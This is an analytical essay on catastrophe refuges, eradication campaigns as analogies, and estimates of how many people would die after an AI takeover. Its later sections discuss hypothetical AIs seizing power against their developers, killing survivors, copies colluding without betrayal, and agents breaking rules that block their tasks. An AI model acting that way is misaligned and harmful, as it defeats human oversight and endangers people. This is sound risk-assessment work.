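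Fear of a disease deadlier than COVID-19 might keep a refuge closed for longer, but if the disease got in, it could disable the refuge's staff. Evidence from COVID-19 can't show which effect would be larger.

Baum and Adams chose China and Western Australia because they had the lowest official case rates among the places in their tables, so the two are poor evidence of how often such refuges succeed. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of which places could best withstand global catastrophes, reports a broader comparison, in which islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people during the pandemic and other places had 194.3. Longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not in other countries. A refuge doesn't have to be an island, but closing the border seems to work much more reliably on islands.

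Organisation mattered as well as geography. Places that tried to exclude or eliminate the virus had slightly fewer deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, while the others had 166.5 excess deaths per 100,000. Many of the successful places were also islands, so the policy can't explain all of the difference.

### Small islands and submarines

Turchin and Green prefer much smaller and more remote places. Their ideal island has between 100 and 1,000 people, fertile land, an energy source, a harbour, and hills high enough to escape a tsunami. They think only a few of Earth's roughly one million islands meet most of these conditions.

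Turchin and Green favour Kerguelen, among other islands. It is a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean, about 3,000 kilometres from Réunion, with no airport. Around 45 people live at its scientific station, and 3,000 sheep live on the main island. But it has no large trees, so survivors might never be able to build ships and leave. Turchin and Green also warn that migratory birds can carry disease to remote islands. Bird flu's arrival on Kerguelen in 2024 showed that this can happen, though the virus would endanger people there only if it could infect them.

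An island can support people for a long time but does little to shield them from a short, violent disaster. A submarine has the opposite strengths. Turchin and Green, in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, propose using nuclear submarines, which make their own oxygen and fresh water and already spend months at sea. Their rough estimates range from small changes to existing ships to a purpose-built fleet:

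| Option | People | Time without outside support | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing military submarines with a second mission | About 1,000 in total | 4 months | Up to $100 million |
| One old submarine, rebuilt | 100 to 300 | 6 months | About $1 billion |
| About ten new submarines, each with its own island port | 2,000 to 5,000 | 50 years | $200 billion |

Turchin and Green favour the cheaper options, which could begin with adding more women to the crews and carrying seeds, books and tools on board. When they wrote in 2017, the crews had too few women to start a lasting population. Submarines also need a port, and if no land is habitable when the food runs out, the crew will die anyway. Turchin and Green call refuges "Plan B" and think it better to prevent the catastrophe.

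### Respirators, filters and sealed rooms

Equipment could protect people where they already live. A 2025 proposal for defence against engineered diseases combines protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, early detection, and the rapid development of vaccines and drugs. The first three don't require predicting which pathogen will appear, because every pathogen has to enter the body to cause harm.

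Protective equipment is the most familiar of the four. Reusable rubber respirators cost about $20 to $80, can last more than ten years in storage, and typically remove at least 99% of particles from the air that the wearer breathes in. If they filtered exhaled air equally well and two people both wore them, the share of particles passing from one person to the other would be

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

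or one in 10,000. The plan is to store enough for the workers who keep power, water and food supplies running, perhaps 12 to 45 million people in the United States. Its budget looks optimistic. Buying 30 million respirators for less than $500 million would require a price below about $17 each. The calculation also assumes that people wear them correctly and have somewhere safe to take them off.

Making ordinary buildings safe is more speculative. The goal is for a randomly chosen group of people to be able to convert a building within two weeks, using materials they have or can get from a stockpile, but nobody has yet shown that such a group could do it.

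A related debate is about low-cost shelters against mirror bacteria. In one design, a family lives in a plastic tent inside a larger building, and a fan pushes air in through several filters in a row. The pressure is higher inside the tent than outside, so air should leak out through any small hole rather than in.

Engineers have tested parts of this idea. Cold War tests at Los Alamos found that filters arranged in a row let through about one particle in a trillion on average, and one in ten billion in the worst case. Those tests did not reach the shelter's target of one in a hundred trillion. The designer found no experiment showing, at the required level, that nothing would enter against the flow of air, so that claim is based on calculations and expert opinion. The complete system still needs long trials with people inside.

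Critics doubt that the shelters' fans, batteries and plastic sheeting would last for years once factories had stopped making spare parts. The designer compares the shelters to lifeboats and would consider it a success if 70% of them worked. How much protection the shelters would give depends on how long people had to stay inside. One critic thought a stay of a few months was realistic but one of decades was close to impossible.

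A more basic objection is that shelters don't protect the crops and ecosystems outside them. The designer admits that food and water are not fully solved, and sees shelters as a way to keep people alive until others find a way to live outside. If no one does, shelters would postpone deaths but not prevent extinction.

### Protection by type of threat

Refuges have worked best against disease that spreads between people, and people in an open refuge can still trade while keeping such a disease out. If the disease persists in the environment, they also need clean air, water and food for as long as the contamination lasts.

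A loss of sunlight is harder to wait out. Switzerland's 4.5 months of food would not last through a nuclear winter of several years. Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight‐reducing catastrophes*, suggest that some southern island nations might survive and help restart civilization elsewhere, if they could also cope with effects beyond farming. Australia scored best of the 38 islands they studied and had the largest food surplus in simulated nuclear winters.

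Iceland ranks well for pandemics, but it is so far north that a loss of sunlight could bring severe cold. Jehn and colleagues also cite research suggesting that frozen ground could damage most drinking-water systems north of 25° latitude. In their review, which Boyd co-wrote, they found no place that could withstand every kind of catastrophe. Australia came closest, but they based this partly on how often researchers had described each country as resilient, and they call their choices illustrative.

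Refuges offer the least assurance against a capable opponent. Beckstead expects powerful hostile forces to have little trouble destroying any survivors. Turchin and Green think a hostile AI might not bother to seek out small, remote groups that posed no immediate risk to it, although it could change its mind later. If they are right, a planned refuge could be in more danger than a remote fishing village, because the refuge is meant to rebuild civilization, and Soares thinks the prospect of rebuilding would give an AI a reason to kill survivors.

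## What changes when the threat pursues a goal

A refuge only has to outlast a cold spell or an epidemic, because neither seeks out survivors, and an epidemic weakens as fewer people remain to infect. An agentic threat can notice that a community has survived and try again. People who hunted the passenger pigeon had no interest in finding the last one, but an adversary that wanted to eliminate a species would search for the remaining survivors.

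Survival in one place is then no longer independent of survival in another, because the adversary can move its effort. Suppose that conservationists want to remove a pest that lives in 20 separate places, and that at first each population has about a 1% chance per year of being eliminated. The average time until the pest is gone depends on what happens as populations disappear:

| Assumption | Average time until none are left |
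|---|---|
| Each population's yearly risk stays at 1% | about 360 years |
| Effort moves to the populations that remain | 100 years |
| Effort moves, but the last two populations are ten times harder to eliminate | 190 years |

Moving the effort cuts the time by more than two-thirds. But if the last populations are hard to find or reach, much of that time saving disappears. In the third case, the last two populations take longer than the first 18 combined.

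Real campaigns against diseases and pests can test whether sustained effort can eliminate a widespread target. They can't establish the odds of eradicating humans, because a virus can't deliberately resist eradication and most of the world wanted these campaigns to succeed.

### Eradication campaigns

People have eradicated only two diseases, smallpox and rinderpest, and both had enormous ranges, which slowed the work but didn't prevent it. Smallpox once infected people on every inhabited continent. The World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign against the disease in 1967, the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. The campaign cost about $300 million at the prices of the time. Rinderpest, a viral disease of cattle and related animals, had its last known outbreak in 2001, and international agencies declared it eradicated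 in 2011.

The global malaria campaign of 1955 to 1969, by contrast, did not eradicate the disease. It helped free much of Europe and several other regions from malaria, but it largely left out sub-Saharan Africa, where malaria was worst. Sri Lanka recorded fewer than 20 cases in 1963 but hundreds of thousands before the decade ended. In 1969 WHO accepted that many countries could not eradicate malaria with the means they had.

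Polio shows how hard the last stage of eradication can be. There were about 350,000 cases in 1988, when the Global Polio Eradication Initiative began, and wild poliovirus now persists only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. According to Global Health Now's *UK cuts imperil polio eradication* (April 2026), there were two cases worldwide in the first three months of the year, and eradication by 2029 had never seemed more achievable.

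Cases then rose sharply. Afghanistan had 42 by late October, twice its total for all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Afghan health authorities blamed the large-scale return of refugees from Pakistan. Pakistan had only six cases by then, compared with 31 the year before, as The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026) reported. Six weeks later the number had doubled to 12, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 12th polio case of 2026* (2026). Four of them were in Bannu, a district where poor security had kept vaccinators from reaching some children.

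That makes at least 54 cases in the two countries this year, far fewer than in 1988, but the goal was zero. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gave 2026 as the target year for stopping the spread of wild polio in the countries where it persists, and the programme is now almost certain to miss it. GPEI had already moved the date for certifying the eradication of wild polio to the end of 2027. Its deadline for one type of vaccine-derived polio is the end of 2029. Vaccine-derived polio can arise when the weakened virus in an oral vaccine spreads among people who lack immunity and regains its ability to cause disease.

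The campaign has had far more money than the one against smallpox, even allowing for inflation. GPEI's *Strategy Extension* gives a budget of $6.9 billion for 2022 to 2029, or more than $860 million a year. Most of this protects children who might otherwise catch polio, so it isn't just the cost of finding the last few cases. But the spending has to continue for as long as the virus survives anywhere, and in October 2025 GPEI (2025) reported a 30% budget cut for 2026 and a $1.7 billion funding gap for its strategy. Pakistan planned to vaccinate more than 45 million children against polio in a single week this December, after the disease had paralysed 12.

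Polio persists despite its small remaining range because vaccinators can't reliably reach every child in a few areas. It spreads from those areas when people travel, so a campaign that reaches 99% of its target can quickly lose progress if it pauses.

Conservationists have a better record with invasive animals on islands. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration tool* (Spatz et al., 2022) counted 1,550 attempts to remove invasive vertebrates, mostly mammals, from 998 islands, and 88% succeeded. Many of these islands are small. The largest rodent project covered about 1,000 square kilometres of South Georgia, cost around £10 million and took from 2011 to 2018, including the final checks. Area isn't the only difficulty, since a 2021 attempt to remove mice from Gough Island, which covers only about 65 square kilometres, failed despite years of preparation.

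An 88% success rate sounds overwhelming, but it would not be enough against a species that lived on many islands. If a pest lived on 20 islands and each attempt had an independent 88% chance of success, the chance of clearing them all at the first try would be

0.88²⁰ ≈ 8%

The chance of clearing every island would rise to about 75% with a second attempt wherever the first had failed, and to about 97% with a third. Being widespread protects the pest very well against a single effort but poorly against repeated ones. The calculation is optimistic about the conservationists' chances, though, because whatever made the first attempt on an island fail may also make the next one fail. It also assumes that nobody runs out of money or patience, as WHO's members did with malaria.

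### People who want everyone dead

A human adversary who wanted to kill all of humanity would have almost no allies, whereas the campaigns against smallpox and polio could ask for help openly because almost everyone stood to gain.

In *Who would destroy the world?* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres grouped by motive the people who might want human extinction. They include religious believers who think they must bring about an apocalypse, radical environmentalists who think the planet would be better off without people, and people who want to end all suffering by ending all life. Others have no cause beyond a personal hatred of humanity. This classification is useful because it distinguishes people who want mass death from those who want everyone dead. Histories of violent groups contain many more examples of people who want mass death.

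Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people in the Tokyo subway in 1995, is the usual example of an apocalyptic group, but its leader taught that followers would survive the coming war and build a new society. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement does want humanity to die out, but through people choosing not to have children, and it rejects killing. Conquerors and governments that committed genocide nearly always wanted their own people to survive.

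Almost no groups have both wanted to kill everyone and tried to do it. This is weak evidence about lone individuals, who may leave no record of what they wanted, and about the future, because it would take only one such group. But it does suggest that most dangerous groups would have a reason to stop before they had killed everyone.

Working together gives an adversary more money, labour and skill, but also more people who might change their minds. Suppose that each member of a conspiracy has a 2% chance per year of leaving and warning someone, independently of the others. The chance that a group keeps its secret for a year is then 0.98ⁿ, where n is the number of members:

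| Members | Chance that nobody gives a warning in a year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 82% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 500 | about 1 in 24,000 |

The rule for independent failure applies here too, but now it works against the adversary. It has the same weakness, because cult members don't decide independently. They hear the same leader every day and may fear the consequences of leaving. Aum murdered members who had turned against it. A warning also helps only if someone acts on it, and people had accused Aum of serious crimes for years before the subway attack. Even so, Aum caused far fewer deaths than it hoped to, despite having thousands of members and a great deal of money, and the police raided it within days of the attack.

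A state could command many more people than any cult. But a state trying to kill everyone would be asking its officials and soldiers to help kill their own families, and it could offer them no reward they would live to enjoy. Ordinary war and persecution don't have this problem, which is one reason they are much more common.

### How AI systems might differ

An AI might not have a family to protect or a future among other people to lose. Copies of the same system might also be unlikely to betray each other, since whatever led one to cooperate would probably lead the rest to do so. The table above would then be a poor guide, because a thousand copies might behave more like one conspirator than a thousand. Their similarity could also help people, since a flaw that exposed one copy might be in all of them.

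Today's systems offer some evidence about how such an adversary might behave. John Clark Levin, a writer on AI, argues in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that AI usually defies humans because it has lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or knowingly malicious persona, and that future systems may fail in similar ways. His account omits a more ordinary kind of disobedience, in which an agent breaks a rule because it obstructs the agent's task. Neither kind amounts to a lasting goal of killing everyone. AI also still relies on people to generate its power, make its chips and repair its machines, so no current system meets RAND's condition of being able to keep going without us.

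### How many people would die after an AI takeover

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research are the most detailed attempt to separate losing control from dying out. He estimates the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25%. A takeover here means that AIs acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power, other than through deals with humans that they largely keep.

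Greenblatt considers three ways that people might die: in the takeover itself, from the industrial expansion that follows, or because an AI actively wants to kill them or change them beyond recognition. His rough figures are:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider death toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die |
| A wish to kill or transform people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
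| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that expansion doesn't kill everyone anyway. The chances of extinction add up to about 25%. If humanity avoids extinction, he expects an average of 35% of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

or about half of everyone alive.

Greenblatt's definition of death includes people whom an AI rewires against their will so thoroughly that they become someone else, even if their bodies live on. It also includes people whom an AI uploads, by scanning their brains and running them as software, but only if they would object to this on reflection. His 25% could therefore include futures in which living humans remain and exclude some in which the biological species has ended, so it is not quite an estimate of the kind of extinction that matters to the dispersal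 argument.

The three causes also affect scattered people differently. Living far apart would not protect people from expansion, but during the takeover an AI would have reason to kill only people who threatened it. Greenblatt wonders whether killing 90% of humanity would improve an AI's chances more than killing 30%. If not, the people least involved in the conflict would probably survive, and many of them live in remote places.

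Human conspirators who turn on each other may expose the plot, but rivalry between AIs could kill people whom a single AI in secure control would have spared. If many different AIs are trying to gain power, at least one is more likely to benefit from mass deaths, and failed attempts to gain power could also kill large numbers of people. Greenblatt also worries about an industrial race in which any AI that paused to protect humans would lose a substantial share of resources to its competitors.

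### Whether a little concern would be enough

Most of the argument under the notes was about Greenblatt's view that an AI that cared even slightly about humans would probably keep them alive. He estimated that sparing people would take well under a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach.

One reader of the Redwood Research notes replied that a billionth of everything could still be a galaxy. The reader compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. The shopper spends the whole budget on peaches rather than setting aside 1% for apples. By the same logic, an AI could prefer a world with humans in it and still always choose an extra galaxy over keeping them.

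Greenblatt answered that there are two kinds of caring. One is like a shopper's interest in apples, which depends on what else the money could buy. The other would lead someone to set aside a small share of their wealth for a cause, however rich they became. He pointed out that even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Critics thought this was true of humans but might not be true of AI.

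This seems to me the right point to disagree about, but nobody can settle it by estimating more precisely what an agent would give up by sparing people.

 Everything depends on what kind of preferences training gives an AI, and the two sides have little evidence about that beyond the human example.

Another reader pointed out that an AI might care slightly about a vast number of things, not only humans. Humans' small share of its concern might then not justify the delay needed to save them. Protection would also take more resources if the AI valued whales and chimpanzees as much as people, since it would have to preserve whole ecosystems.

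Greenblatt became somewhat gloomier after further thought. In a later comment he put the chance that an AI would itself care enough at about 35%. He gave a 75% chance that others, such as aliens it might one day meet, would make sparing humans worth its while, but only if the AI cared about such deals and nobody offered more for a different outcome. Even if the two chances were independent and those conditions always held, the chance of at least one motive would be

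1 − 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 84%

which is about the 85% in the original notes. He agreed that the two are linked, so the combined chance should be lower. He also raised his estimate that expansion would kill more than half of humanity, or do something as bad to them, to about 35%.

Other readers thought the takeover itself was the greater danger. Greenblatt had noted that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. These readers replied that coup leaders want people to rule and goods to sell abroad, while an AI might need neither. Greenblatt accepted that indiscriminate killing might help an AI more than it helps a general, but argued that an AI that could gain power gradually would often do better to avoid provoking a response. Both points are reasonable, and which one applies probably depends on how secure the AI believes its position is.

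### Levin's all-or-nothing forecast

Levin thinks outcomes in which about half of humanity dies are unlikely. People who saw an AI making the planet uninhabitable would fight back, and would either stop it early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids also tend to limit the damage until they fail, after which deaths can rise suddenly. Levin's overall forecast, which includes futures without a takeover, is:

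| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant kept in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| Between 1% and 99% of people die | 8% |
| Fewer than 1% die | 63% |

Levin concludes that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average, far more than Greenblatt's estimate of half. Levin appears to count only the futures in the top two rows as takeovers. If half of humanity dies in the middle row, the average for those two rows is (29 + 4) / 37, or 89%. But an AI might take control and kill hardly anyone, as Greenblatt allows. If ten of the remaining 63 percentage points were such takeovers, the average would drop to about 70%. Part of the gap between the two forecasts may therefore come from different definitions of takeover.

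Levin supports the all-or-nothing pattern by comparing it to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. But everyone on an airliner is in the same place, so the comparison doesn't address dispersal. The point about hospitals and power grids has a similar gap, because their failure would be disastrous for most people but would make little difference to communities that have never had them. Levin's strongest argument for the risk of extinction is that an AI powerful enough to kill billions might soon have far more power than it needed to kill everyone. The difference between killing most people and killing everyone might then matter little.

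### What happens when a more capable group arrives

Another way to estimate the danger is to look at past events that the arrival of a superhuman AI might resemble. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects several sets of such events, called reference classes. Depending on how they are combined, they suggest a 0.01% to 17% chance of AI-caused human extinction by 2070, with averages of about 0.03% to 4%. They also suggest that AI would control 5% to 60% of the resources now available to humans, with averages of about 16% to 26%. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and intends the numbers as a starting point.

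In the most relevant cases, a newly capable species met less capable ones. These cases include the large animals that died out soon after humans arrived, the birds lost to invasive mammals on islands, and projections of future mammal extinctions. Estimates of the share of species lost over 50 years range from zero to 67%. Their ordinary weighted average is 6.7%, about 13 times the geometric average (0.5%), which gives very low estimates more influence.

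Some of the lower estimates adjust for humans being exceptional, since most new species never dominate the planet. That adjustment makes sense if a superhuman AI would be like a typical new species, but if it would be to humans what humans have been to other animals, the adjustment removes the most relevant evidence. Freitas-Groff accepts that the more weight people put on what humans have done to other species, the more they should worry about AI.

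Past inventions give a different estimate. None has caused human extinction, so the answer depends on how someone turns a record of zero into a probability. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical rule that gives, after n threatening inventions without an extinction,

0.5 / (n + 1)

The estimate is 0.61% with 81 inventions, the lowest figure in the class, and about 6% with seven, close to the highest. The count depends on which inventions someone thinks looked threatening at the time, and another common rule would roughly double both results.

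Yudkowsky has complained that people use reference classes to end an argument, and others call the practice "reference-class tennis" because each side offers the comparison it prefers. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that listing the comparisons at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a very high or very low estimate.

On most of these comparisons, takeover is much more likely than extinction. Humans have taken over a large share of the world's land, and most other species have survived, though often in smaller numbers and in places that people didn't want. But those species still have places to live partly because humans have not yet found a use for all the land, and partly because some people chose to protect it.
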